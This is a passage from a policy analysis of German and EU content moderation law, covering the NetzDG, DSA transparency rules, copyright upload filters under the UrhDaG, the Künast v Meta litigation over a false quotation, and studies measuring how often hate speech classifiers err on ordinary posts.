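The EU's voluntary code of conduct on hate speech, which Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft signed in May 2016, is another possible cause. Echikson and Knodt report that the average removal rate for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose from 52% in the first test under the code, in December 2016, to 100% in the third, a year later. Rates also rose across the EU, including in countries without a similar law. But the German figure for the third test is based on only about 200 posts reported by two organisations, and the companies knew by then that the NetzDG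 was coming. The tests also measured responses to complaints, not automatic detection.

Liesching and colleagues find some evidence of the NetzDG's influence in how quickly YouTube acted. YouTube handled most reported posts within 24 hours, even when it removed them under its own rules, and they treat that deadline as unique to the NetzDG. But the companies had already promised in 2015 to deal with most complaints within 24 hours, and they repeated the promise in the EU code. YouTube's remark about avoiding fines is stronger evidence, but it concerns complaints, not classifiers.

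The companies attributed little of their moderation to the NetzDG. YouTube told the researchers that the law had not led it to remove more criminal posts. Twitter pointed out that it could block posts in a single country before the law existed, and Facebook stressed that it looked for hate speech whether or not anyone complained. All three had an interest in presenting their moderation as voluntary, so their answers are limited evidence of the law's effect.

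The NetzDG probably gave companies one more reason to find criminal posts early, especially in Germany. The evidence does not support the claim that it caused the worldwide growth of classifiers, so lawmakers cannot cite that growth as proof of what a legal mandate achieves.

### What companies had to disclose about automation

The early NetzDG reports covered complaints, so they left out the largest part of the companies' moderation. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter voluntarily published figures on removals under their platform rules, but in considerably different formats, and Twitter gave the least detail.

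The 2021 amendment partly closed this gap. Networks now had to describe in their half-yearly reports any automatic methods they used to find posts for removal, including the basics of how these methods worked and how widely they were used. They also had to give general information about the training data, explain how they checked the results, and state how far they supported researchers in studying these methods. The amendment did not require them to publish an error rate, so a network could comply with a general description that didn't show how often its classifiers were wrong about German posts.

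The DSA goes further by requiring platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. When a platform removes a post, it must also tell the author whether it used automation to find the post or to decide to remove it. All but the smallest online platforms send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database run by the European Commission.

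The database depends on what the companies choose to enter. In more than 99% of cases, they state that a post broke their terms of service, not that it was illegal. Platforms have thus continued to judge posts by their own rules since the DSA replaced the NetzDG, and the database is not a reliable measure of how much illegal content they remove.

### How long illegal posts stayed online

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used this database to calculate how long posts stayed online after publication, rather than after a complaint. The NetzDG reports had left this out. The study covered posts removed in 2024 that the platforms had expressly classified as illegal, and excluded X because its data looked suspicious.

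They then fitted the curve P(t) = e^(−t/τ) to the delays, where P(t) is the share of posts still online t days after publication and τ (tau) is the average time before removal. With Facebook's τ of 31 days, about 37% of the posts would still be online after 31 days.

| Platform | Removals analysed | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
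| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages are too optimistic in one respect, because the curve gives little weight to the few posts that stayed up for a very long time. They also mix very different kinds of illegal content, and about 92% of the YouTube removals concerned copyright. For hate speech alone, the estimates were 12 days on YouTube and 10 days on TikTok, so YouTube's apparent slowness has little to do with the kind of post the NetzDG targeted. The audit also leaves out the great majority of removals, which platforms justify under their own rules and may carry out much faster.

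Even so, a delay of 10 or 12 days is far longer than the 24 hours in which networks usually dealt with complaints under the NetzDG. Truong and colleagues explain the difference by noting that platforms still report reacting to notices within a day in the median case. Most of the delay therefore seems to occur before anyone reports the post or software detects it, and a deadline that starts with a complaint cannot shorten that period.

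To estimate how much the delay matters, the researchers simulated the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 accounts, using part of a real Twitter network. When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut both the amount of illegal content in users' feeds and the number of times users saw it by at least about 95%. With an average delay of one day, views fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation.

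The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, for example that illegal posts are as appealing to users as lawful ones and equally easy to detect. The general case for proactive detection over faster handling of complaints is more secure, since people see most posts soon after publication. But the researchers warn against turning this result into a strict deadline for every post. They recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. While a platform examines a doubtful post, it could show the post to fewer people instead of deleting it.

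An output filter on a generative model can act before the user sees anything, which removes the delay. But it has to decide within seconds, and it cannot show a doubtful answer to fewer people while someone reviews it, because usually only one person is waiting for the answer.

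## German rules that come closer to requiring filters

Some German rules push platforms towards automatic detection, though the NetzDG did not require networks to search for criminal posts. A copyright act of 2021 requires large upload platforms to block films, songs and other works that copyright owners have identified. Courts in Frankfurt have also ordered Facebook to find copies of a post they had already judged unlawful. In both cases the software searches for a known item, which is much easier than deciding whether new speech is criminal.

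### How the copyright act works

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform escapes liability if it makes its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep offline specific works that rightholders have identified. It must also remove a work promptly after a complaint and try to stop it from reappearing. The directive does not mention upload filters, but a platform that receives millions of uploads can hardly meet these duties without them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted this because there seemed to be no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools at the time, according to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022).

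Germany implemented Article 17 in a separate statute, the Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz (UrhDaG), which applied from 1 August 2021, according to the justice ministry's summary, *Act to adapt copyright law*. A rightholder, such as a film studio, starts the process by asking a platform to block a work and supplying what the platform needs to recognise it, usually a reference file. The draft the government sent to parliament, *Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Sharing Content Service Providers* (2021), calls this "qualified blocking" and distinguishes it from "simple blocking", in which the platform removes an upload after a rightholder reports it.

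For qualified blocking, the software turns the reference file into a digital fingerprint and compares every upload with it. A match shows that an upload contains part of the film, but not whether the user was allowed to use it. German law permits quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche without the owner's consent. A parody, as the CJEU defined it in 2014, must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery, and a fingerprint match is evidence only of the first.

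The act therefore gives the software a simpler question. It presumes that a use is permitted if the upload contains less than half of the other person's work, combines it with other content, and either makes only minor use of the work or carries the user's own mark that the use is legal. A use is minor if it serves no commercial purpose, or earns only insignificant revenue, and stays within these limits:

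| Material taken from one work | Limit for minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Audio | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

Images are exempt from the rule about half a work, because people rarely quote half a photograph. An earlier ministry draft allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes. The final numbers are a political compromise and don't follow from the legal definition of parody or quotation.

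### A film clip in a parody

Suppose someone uploads a two-minute sketch that mocks a 90-minute disaster film and includes 12 seconds of it. The studio has asked the platform to block the film, and the software finds the match. The platform must still let the sketch go online, because the clip is shorter than 15 seconds and less than half of the film, the sketch adds new material, and the user earns nothing from it. The platform notifies the studio, which can complain, and owes the film's authors a payment for the minor use.

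If the clip lasts 40 seconds, the use is no longer minor, so the platform must tell the user about the studio's request and let them mark the sketch as legally permitted. The sketch goes online if the user marks it as a parody; otherwise, the platform blocks it.

The studio can still argue that the sketch is not a parody, but it has to give reasons. The platform hears both sides, and an impartial human decides within a week. The sketch normally stays online until then. However, a trusted rightholder can have it blocked immediately. To do so, the rightholder must have a person check the sketch, then declare that the presumption is wrong and that the sketch significantly harms the film's commercial use.

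The presumption leads to mistakes in both directions. A holiday video with 12 seconds of a pop song in the background passes the test, although it is neither a parody nor a quotation. A critic's video that shows an entire 20-second advertisement to criticize it fails, because it uses more than half of the advertisement. The software may block the video even if the quotation is lawful, and the critic then has to complain.

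The act also changes what these mistakes cost the platform. A platform is not liable for a presumably permitted upload while the complaint procedure runs, so the cost of leaving up an unlawful one (U in the threshold formula) falls to about zero. Blocking a lawful one (O) costs more, because associations representing users can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks permitted uses. With U at zero, the threshold is 1, and the platform gains nothing by blocking such an upload as a precaution. The NetzDG had no comparable protection for a network that left a doubtful post up while it examined a complaint.

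Rightholders could abuse the system by claiming works that belong to someone else or to nobody, and users could abuse it by marking pirated clips as parodies. The act requires platforms to exclude rightholders who repeatedly make false claims from the blocking procedure for a reasonable period, and to stop users from marking their uploads if they repeatedly do so falsely. A rightholder who makes a false claim deliberately or carelessly may also have to pay damages.

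### The condition in *Poland v Parliament*

Poland asked the CJEU to annul the part of Article 17 that leads to filtering. It argued that algorithms would block uploads, including lawful ones, before anyone had seen them. The court rejected the challenge on 26 April 2022, but it did so by reading strict limits into the directive.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU accepted that checking uploads in advance restricts freedom of expression. The restriction is justified only because the directive limits it. Article 17 requires platforms to make best efforts against unlawful uploads, but it prescribes a result for lawful ones, which must stay available. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would therefore be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also do not have to block an upload in advance if they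 would need to assess independently whether it is lawful. In such cases, the rightholder has to report the upload first.

The court did not specify an acceptable error rate, and it left member states to strike the balance in their own legislation. Germany had tried to do so a year earlier. Its presumption fits the judgment well for short clips and marked parodies, which the software doesn't block, but less well for the critic's 20-second advertisement, which the filter can block even though the use is lawful. The CJEU did not review the German act, so nobody yet knows whether the court would accept that mistake as long as the critic can complain.

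### What is known about errors

The best public figures come from YouTube, whose matching system, Content ID, is older than both the directive and the German act. In the first half of 2021 rightholders made about 722 million claims through it worldwide, nearly all of them automatic. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. In 2024 YouTube counted more than 2.2 billion claims, and uploaders again disputed fewer than 1% of them.

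Successful disputes in 2021 amount to about 0.3% of all claims, which is a poor estimate of the error rate. Many uploaders with a good case never dispute a claim, because they do not know their rights, fear a penalty or have little at stake. In about nine out of ten cases, the rightholder leaves the video online and collects its advertising revenue, so the uploader may hardly notice. On the other hand, a rightholder who doesn't answer a dispute in time loses it even if the claim was correct. The figures are also worldwide, so they cannot show whether German users have had fewer lawful videos blocked since August 2021.

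They also combine two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the software finds a match where there is none. In 2018, for example, a musician's ten-hour recording of white noise attracted five copyright claims because other people had registered similar noise as their own. In other cases, as with the parody, the match is correct but the use is lawful. Better fingerprints can reduce only the first kind of mistake. The German presumption addresses the second, and counting how many marked uploads survive a complaint would be a useful test of it.

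### Künast's false quotation

Copyright owners can give a platform their works before anyone uploads them, but a person defamed by a false post can only react once it is online. By then, other users may have copied it many times. The Green politician Renate Künast has been in court with Facebook's owner, Meta, over this problem since 2021.

In a television discussion in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin got the politician Aygül Özkan's surname wrong. Künast replied that integration begins with Sarrazin, as a German, remembering Özkan's name (Nicolaus 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*). A picture that later spread on Facebook showed Künast's photograph, name and party beside an altered version of her reply, in which integration begins with Germans learning Turkish. She publicly disowned the altered quote in 2015, but the picture continued to circulate.

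According to the judgment of LG Frankfurt (2022), the city's regional court, Künast reported one copy of the picture as defamation through the NetzDG form on 28 February 2021. Facebook replied that it saw nothing unlawful. On 1 April her lawyer explained that the quotation was invented, named a second copy, and asked Facebook to block all identical and equivalent pictures. By 12 April Facebook had blocked only the first copy, although its fact-checking partner had already labelled the second as a false quotation. Künast sued on 23 April, with support from HateAid, an organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Over the next nine months Facebook blocked six more copies, a few at a time.

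The regional court ruled for Künast on 8 April 2022 and awarded her €10,000 in compensation. It ordered Meta to stop making available any identical or equivalent picture that was on Facebook when the judgment became final, and threatened a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order would require Meta to search what users had already posted, but not to check new uploads before publication. The court stressed that Meta could comply without upload filters.

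### How Facebook could find the copies

According to the judgment, users had cropped the picture, recoloured it, added frames or typing errors, or changed individual pixels too slightly for anyone to see. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from an image file, and identical files have the same hash. The users' changes can produce different hashes, so a search for exact copies would miss many of these versions.

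Facebook's software can therefore accept hashes that are similar but not identical. Suppose each hash has 64 ones and zeros, and the hash of a cropped copy differs from the original's in five places. A program that accepts only identical hashes misses the copy, but one that allows up to eight differences finds it, along with some unrelated images that look similar. The number of differences allowed works like a classifier's threshold. Other programs then compare the possible matches more closely and read the text in the picture.

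A user who posts the picture with the caption "She never said this" is correcting the lie, so the post is lawful. Both sides agreed that software could not reliably recognise such corrections and that a human had to decide. They disagreed about whether the law could require a human decision when nobody had complained about that particular copy.

Meta relied on *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a 2019 CJEU judgment about insults against an Austrian politician on Facebook. Under that judgment, a court may order a platform to remove posts equivalent to one it has found unlawful, but only if the order defines them precisely enough that the platform need not make an independent assessment. Meta argued that reading captions was such an assessment. LG Frankfurt disagreed, because its own judgment had already settled that the quotation was false and unlawful. Staff would only have to check whether a post presented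 the quotation as genuine, and only for posts the software had found, not everything that 2.9 billion users upload.

The court's answer works for most of the copies in the case, where users abused Künast in the captions and plainly took the quotation as real. It is weaker when the caption is ironic or when an article about disinformation reproduces the picture. Because of cases like these, the Bundestag had dropped the duty to remove copies when it passed the NetzDG in 2017.

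On 25 January 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld most of the ruling but cancelled the compensation because it did not consider Meta's failure serious enough. The judges held that a picture can be equivalent even if someone has added words or graphics, as long as it gives the false impression that Künast said the sentence. They also considered it reasonable to expect human review of individual cases where necessary. HateAid (2024) celebrated the decision as a landmark.

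*Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024), by the law firm Heuking, defends this as compatible with EU law. It argues that the CJEU expected platforms to use software to find equivalent posts, not to assess them, and that software could not yet recognise irony or sarcasm. The technical point is now weaker, because current language models recognise irony far better than the tools of 2024 did. But using a model to interpret a caption still involves judging its meaning, so the legal question remains the same.

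In March 2025 the same appeal court extended the duty to deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated videos or images. A doctor had reported a fake video that showed him advertising a slimming product, and the court held that Meta then had to look for nearly identical versions itself.

### *Russmedia* and the questions to the EU court

Both sides appealed, and the case went to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta argued there that an order to remove content "similar in essence" was too vague and technically impossible to follow. The judges heard the case in February 2025 but suspended it to wait for a CJEU ruling on a Romanian website.

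That ruling, *Russmedia*, came on 2 December 2025. A user of the Romanian company's online marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The CJEU held that the operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent, and refuse to publish the advertisement if neither is true.

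Until then, platforms had generally only had to remove illegal content promptly once they knew about it, as Heuking's *New ruling from Luxembourg breaks with existing principles of platform liability* (2026) explains. *Russmedia* goes further than the Künast judgments because it requires a check before publication, even without an earlier complaint. The liability exemption for hosting services does not protect an operator from these privacy duties. Another law firm, Loschelder (2026), thinks the exemption's successor in the DSA probably doesn't either, and expected the ruling to affect Künast's case directly. The German Women Lawyers' Association (djb) welcomed the ruling in *EuGH stärkt Betroffene digitaler Gewalt auf Online-Plattformen* (2025) as a gain for victims of online abuse.

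It was still unclear whether a ruling about classified advertisements also covered a social network, where users publish far more and mostly talk about other people. On 27 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the Künast case again and referred questions on six points to the CJEU. An AFP report, Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, lists several. The court asks whether a network without editorial control is fully responsible for personal data in its users' posts, and whether it can still rely on the liability exemption. It also asks whether a platform must look for similar posts only automatically or must also have people assess them.

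Künast told the court that a private individual cannot hire 30 people to search the world for equivalent posts. Her lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told Nicolaus that a favourable CJEU decision would carry more weight than a German one because courts across Europe would follow it. The same would be true of an unfavourable decision. More than five years after Künast sued, no final judgment yet obliges Meta to find the remaining copies.

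### Matching a known item and judging new speech

The Künast case shows how gradually one task turns into the other:

| Post | How software can find it | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy without a caption | Identical hash | Nothing, once a court has ruled |
| Cropped or recoloured copy | Similar hash and text recognition | Whether it is really the same picture |
| Copy with a caption | Similar hash and text recognition | Whether the caption exposes the lie |
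| New false quotation | No original to compare it with | Whether the person said it and whether the post is unlawful |

Matching also produces far fewer false positives than classification when prohibited items are rare. Suppose a network searches 100 million images for 1,000 copies of an unlawful one. A matching program that finds 95% of the copies and wrongly flags one in a million of the other images would produce 950 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, which staff could check in a few days. A classifier that finds as many copies but wrongly flags 1% of the other images would produce about a million wrong flags, and only about 0.1% of all its flags would be correct.

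Safeguards are easier to write for filters that match uploads to an original work, because legislators can refer to that work. The UrhDaG, for example, can protect film clips of up to 15 seconds. A length limit wouldn't work for incitement to hatred, because three words can be a crime and a history lesson can lawfully quote a whole Nazi speech. A copyrighted work also has an owner who can receive notice of each disputed upload, complain about it and accept payment for a clip that stays online. Incitement against a minority has no such owner, and payment would hardly make up for leaving a call to violence online for a week while someone considers a complaint.

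This advantage applies only to finding a known item. The parody and the caption show that a correct match can still be lawful, and the German rules handle such cases by letting the user mark the upload or by asking a human. Legislators who cite hash matching as proof that filters are accurate therefore show only that filters can find known items, not that they can tell whether an upload is lawful.

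A law could require similar matching for generative models, for example through an output filter that blocks known abuse images or the lyrics of particular songs. A German court has already ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. Such a law could define how many words or seconds the model may reproduce. If a law instead required models to refuse requests that might help someone commit fraud, the filter would have no original to compare them with. A law for generative models also could not easily copy the rule that a disputed upload stays online until someone has decided the complaint, because a provider cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

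## How often hate speech classifiers are wrong

Hate speech classifiers make many mistakes when they check everything people post, mainly because hate speech is rare. In the largest test on ordinary posts, no classifier could find most of the hateful ones without also flagging many acceptable ones. But the classifiers tended to rank hateful posts near the top, so they can help human moderators decide what to read first.

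### One day of tweets

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a record of every public tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022. They drew random samples in eight languages, including German, and in four English-speaking countries, plus samples weighted towards tweets that had quickly attracted likes and replies.

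Three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules at the time. A hateful tweet attacked a group defined by a characteristic such as race, religion or gender, or incited violence against it. An offensive tweet was abusive or profane but did not attack such a group.

On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. In German, 74 of 30,000 tweets (0.25%) were hateful, and six of those threatened or called for violence. All the German results are rough because there were so few hateful tweets.

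The researchers then ran widely used hate speech classifiers on the random samples, along with Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. They compared the programs by average precision, which summarises how precise a classifier remains as its threshold falls and its recall rises. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that ranked the German tweets at random would score about 0.0025, the share of them that were hateful. The best result for German was 0.12, nearly 50 times better than chance but still far from reliable. The best scores for other languages ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French.

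No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a much newer language model from OpenAI, by giving it a definition of hate speech and asking for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. The researchers had told it to count even subtle negativity towards a group as hate, which may explain some of the false positives.

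Classifiers do much better in the tests that researchers usually publish than on ordinary tweets. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the best German classifier had an average precision of 97% on short sentences written to test known difficulties, 64% on existing research datasets, and 19% on ordinary German tweets from a single day in 2022. Hate is much more common in the research datasets than on Twitter, and often has different targets. A legislator who relied on the published tests would expect far fewer mistakes than the software makes in use.

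### Why most flagged tweets are not hateful

Across the eight languages, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. That is a good ranking, but it makes a poor filter. Of 100,000 tweets, 290 would be hateful. If a platform set its threshold to flag the top 3,200, it would get these results:

| 100,000 tweets | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 145 | 3,055 | 3,200 |
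| Not flagged | 145 | 96,655 | 96,800 |
| Total | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,200 tweets the classifier flags, 145 are hateful, a precision of about 4.5%. Precision is this low even though the classifier wrongly flags only about 3% of acceptable tweets.

The example combines averages across languages, so it does not describe any one language exactly. If the classifier ranked German tweets as well as it ranks tweets on average, its precision at the German base rate of 0.25% would be 3.9%, but it may rank them better or worse.

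A flagged tweet in this example has on average a 4.5% chance of being hateful, so automatically deleting all flagged tweets saves the company money only if leaving up a hateful tweet costs it more than 21 times as much as removing an acceptable one. Otherwise the company does better to raise its threshold and miss more hateful tweets.

### Which posts the software misjudges

Offensive language causes the most false positives. Someone who swears at a referee may use the same words as someone who abuses an ethnic group, and offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones. Among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest in the 2026 study, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful.

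This figure makes the classifiers look slightly worse than they are. The top 0.5% of a 30,000-tweet sample is 150 tweets, but the German sample contained only 74 hateful ones, so even with a perfect ranking, about half of the top 150 would not have been hateful. The HateDay paper mostly avoids this problem because it looks at the top 50 tweets in each sample, and most samples contained more than 50 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues still found that 32% of these top-ranked tweets were offensive but not hateful.

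Quotation is another common cause of errors. In one high-scoring tweet, a user repeated a hateful word only to ask whether a certain political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hate, often has to repeat it too.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found this problem in AutoMod, the filter used by the large live-streaming platform Twitch. They sent more than 107,000 comments to closed test channels and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked. At the strictest setting, it caught only 22% of the hateful comments. In two collections of hate expressed mostly without slurs, it caught 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to educate people or to encourage a minority. The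 researchers chose difficult examples and did not test German, so these are not error rates for ordinary German posts. But the results suggest that the filter relied heavily on particular words and little on how people used them.

Sometimes a post can't be judged from its text alone. One reply in the HateDay sample said only that "illegal migrants" say it themselves. Whether that is hateful depends on the tweet it answers, which neither the classifier nor the annotators saw. Another tweet called emigration a catastrophe and got a high score, although it would have attacked newcomers only if the author had written "immigration".

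The classifiers also miss some kinds of hate more than others. In 10 of the 12 HateDay samples, hate against political groups made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets. Research collections contain relatively little political hate, so classifiers trained on them get few examples of it. The best classifiers did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in the research collections resembled those on Twitter. Their performance showed no such relationship with the amount of training data, so a platform may gain little from collecting more examples of the same kind.

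People also disagree about whether these posts are hateful. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the 2026 study it was 0.50 overall and 0.62 for German. Of 423 tweets that the study finally counted as hateful, only 103 had been labelled hateful by all three annotators, and 169 by just one. The first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful and corrected labels where necessary.

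A classifier that disagrees with one of these labels may not be clearly wrong. But disagreement over labels is unlikely to explain the low precision. In the example, annotators found 145 hateful tweets among the 3,200 flagged, and they would have had to find 1,600 for precision to reach 50%.

### The same post under different rules

A classifier's decision can be correct under a platform's rules but wrong under German criminal law. Insulting one person can be a crime in Germany, and the NetzDG covered that offence. But a tweet that calls a politician an idiot does not attack a protected group, so it would count as offensive, not hateful, in the 2026 study. Flagging it as hateful would be a false positive, even if a German court might convict the person who wrote it.

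The two Twitter studies also defined hate speech differently. HateDay included attacks on political groups, which accounted for up to two-thirds of the hateful tweets in German, and it put the German base rate at 1.0%. The 2026 study followed Twitter's own policy, which did not protect people for their politics, and found a base rate of 0.25% in tweets from the same day. Its best average precision for German was also lower, at 12% instead of 19%. A lower base rate tends to reduce average precision even when the software stays the same.

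The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to some simple cases. The last column gives only likely answers, since a German court would consider the context.

| Post | HateDay | Twitter's rules in 2022 | German criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to hunt down Muslims | Hateful | Hateful | Probably incitement |
| "I hate women" | Hateful | Hateful | Probably lawful |
| "Greens are vermin" | Hateful | Offensive | Depends on context |
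| An insult aimed at one politician | Offensive | Offensive | Possibly a crime |
| A history teacher's quotation of a Nazi slogan | Neutral | Neutral | Lawful |

Platforms build their software around their own rules. Meta trains its classifiers on the decisions of human reviewers, who mark which company policy a post breaks, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A classifier for German criminal law would need examples labelled by people who know that law. Even then it could not decide every case from the text alone, because defamation may depend on whether a factual claim in the post is true.

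If a law requires a company to filter "illegal hate speech", the company's software must therefore do something that neither Twitter study measured. Good results under platform rules would not show that the software can apply the law.

### Ranking posts for human review

Because the classifiers rank hateful tweets well, a platform can use them to choose what moderators read and leave the decisions to the moderators. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. The software scores each tweet for hatefulness and gives extra weight to tweets already attracting likes, replies and shares. Moderators start at the top of the list and continue until their time runs out. Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, and three moderators judge each tweet to reduce mistakes.

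Preventing 80% of exposure to German hate speech in this way would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum NetzDG fine of €50 million (about $52.5 million in 2022). The researchers measured exposure by the likes, replies and shares that hateful tweets received in their first ten minutes.

At the study's German wage of $15.15 an hour, $21 million pays for about 470 moderators working eight hours every day. They could judge about 125,000 tweets a day, nearly a tenth of all original tweets in German. Even if those tweets included every hateful German tweet posted that day, fewer than three in 100 would be hateful, so the moderators would spend nearly all their time confirming that posts could stay up.

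The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to $3.4 million if only one moderator reviews each tweet and moderators read twice as fast, but more human mistakes would probably get through. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from $8 million to $30 million. These figures cover moderators' wages but not managers, training or software.

The German estimate also looks rough because it reverses the English pattern. In English, preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets costs much less than having moderators read 80% of those tweets, because a few popular ones account for most of the exposure. In German, preventing 80% of exposure costs more than reading 80% of hateful tweets, which costs only $13.6 million. The two calculations use different samples, each with few hateful German tweets, so chance may explain the difference.

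The researchers conclude that maximum fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. But spending $21 million a year to avoid a $52.5 million fine pays only if it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by about 40 percentage points. Facebook's fine was only €2 million, and no company had reason to expect the maximum every two or three years. The comparison shows that a company of Twitter's size could afford the work, but it doesn't show that the NetzDG, which covered only reported posts, gave the company enough reason to pay for it.

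Ranking is of little use to an output filter on a generative model, which usually has no reviewer to pass a doubtful answer to.

### What platforms publish about their errors

The DSA requires companies to publish accuracy figures, but they measure accuracy in different ways. Facebook uses an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that it later restores. According to Meta, the rate in the first half of 2025 was 18.5% for German posts, 10.7% for English, 15.7% for French and 23.1% for Italian.

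Meta warns that this rate is only an approximate guide to errors. Facebook sometimes restores a post for reasons other than a mistaken removal, and a wrongly removed post stays down if nobody notices the mistake. The rate could be higher in a language whose speakers appeal more often, even if the software worked as well in that language as in others. The rate also leaves out prohibited posts that the software missed.

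The German figure covers all of Facebook's rules, and hate speech affects it little. Facebook's software removed 19.3 million posts in the EU in that half-year. More than half were spam, and about 2% were hateful conduct, Facebook's term for hate speech. Meta does not break down the overturn rate by both language and rule, so nobody can calculate it for German hate speech.

Facebook's figures on complaints are limited evidence of how often its classifiers are wrong, since they cover the whole EU and include removals by human reviewers. Users complained about 197,216 removals for hateful conduct, and Facebook restored 22,804 posts, or about 12% of that number. The share was 55% for nudity and sexual activity. Facebook thus seems to uphold its hate speech decisions more often than its nudity decisions, but it judged these complaints itself.

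Meta also gives an overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, which is lower than the rate for any language on Facebook. It understates the error rate for German posts by a factor of more than four. The combined figure probably includes account closures, which the language figures leave out. Facebook's software closed more than 105 million accounts in the EU in the same six months, most of them for reasons unrelated to any particular post.

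Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the worldwide precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* stated that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content worldwide. Both figures can be true because the second also counts content that Meta left up. If users publish a million posts and the company removes 5,000 of them, 500 by mistake, then 10% of its removals are wrong but only 0.05% of all posts are affected. The share of removals that are wrong is more useful for judging the filter, while the share of all content wrongly removed better indicates how often an average user will encounter a mistake.

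TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, but gave no separate figure for German. For the second half of the year, Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of prohibited content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these decisions. High accuracy can mean little when prohibited posts are rare. In the Twitter example, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.71% of tweets correctly but find none of the hateful ones.

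These company figures look far better than the 4.5% precision in the Twitter example, but they do not refute it. They include spam and other content that is easier to recognise than hate speech. Companies can also use information that outside researchers lack, such as a user's earlier posts. They can set a high threshold for automatic removal too, though this leaves more prohibited posts online.

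Appeals provide some evidence about those missed posts. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People chose which decisions to challenge, and most of the hate speech complaints came from France, Belgium and Italy, so 70% is not an error rate for German posts. The figure also does not separate mistakes by software from mistakes by human reviewers.

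### What newer models would have to achieve

Language models can take more context into account than older classifiers, and companies have begun to use them for moderation. Meta reported in late 2025 that the latest models had beaten both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, and in 2026 it began to introduce more advanced AI systems more widely. This result does not show that the same models can tell a hateful post from an offensive one, because impersonation is easier to judge in one respect: the account can be compared with a real celebrity.

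GPT-5.1's poor precision on tweets also doesn't show the best AI can do. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions, without training the model for the task. A fair test of a newer model would use a random sample of German posts and report both precision and recall.

Such a test is demanding because so few German tweets are hateful. Suppose a legislator wants a filter that finds 80% of hateful tweets and is right about 90% of those it flags. Of 100,000 German tweets, about 250 are hateful, so the filter must find 200 of them and wrongly flag no more than 22 others, or about one in 4,500 acceptable tweets. The average classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged about one in 33 acceptable tweets and found only half of the hateful ones.

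Better models could also make mistakes harder to see. Meta plans to use AI to measure how much prohibited content is on its platforms. If the measurement model misclassifies the same posts as the moderation model, the published figures will not show those errors. Human reviewers would still need to check a random sample of posts, including ones that neither model flagged.

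## Whether lawful posts were removed

Lawful posts disappeared from German social networks while the NetzDG was in force, but nobody has established how many were removed because of the law. Much of the evidence on over-blocking addresses a slightly different question.

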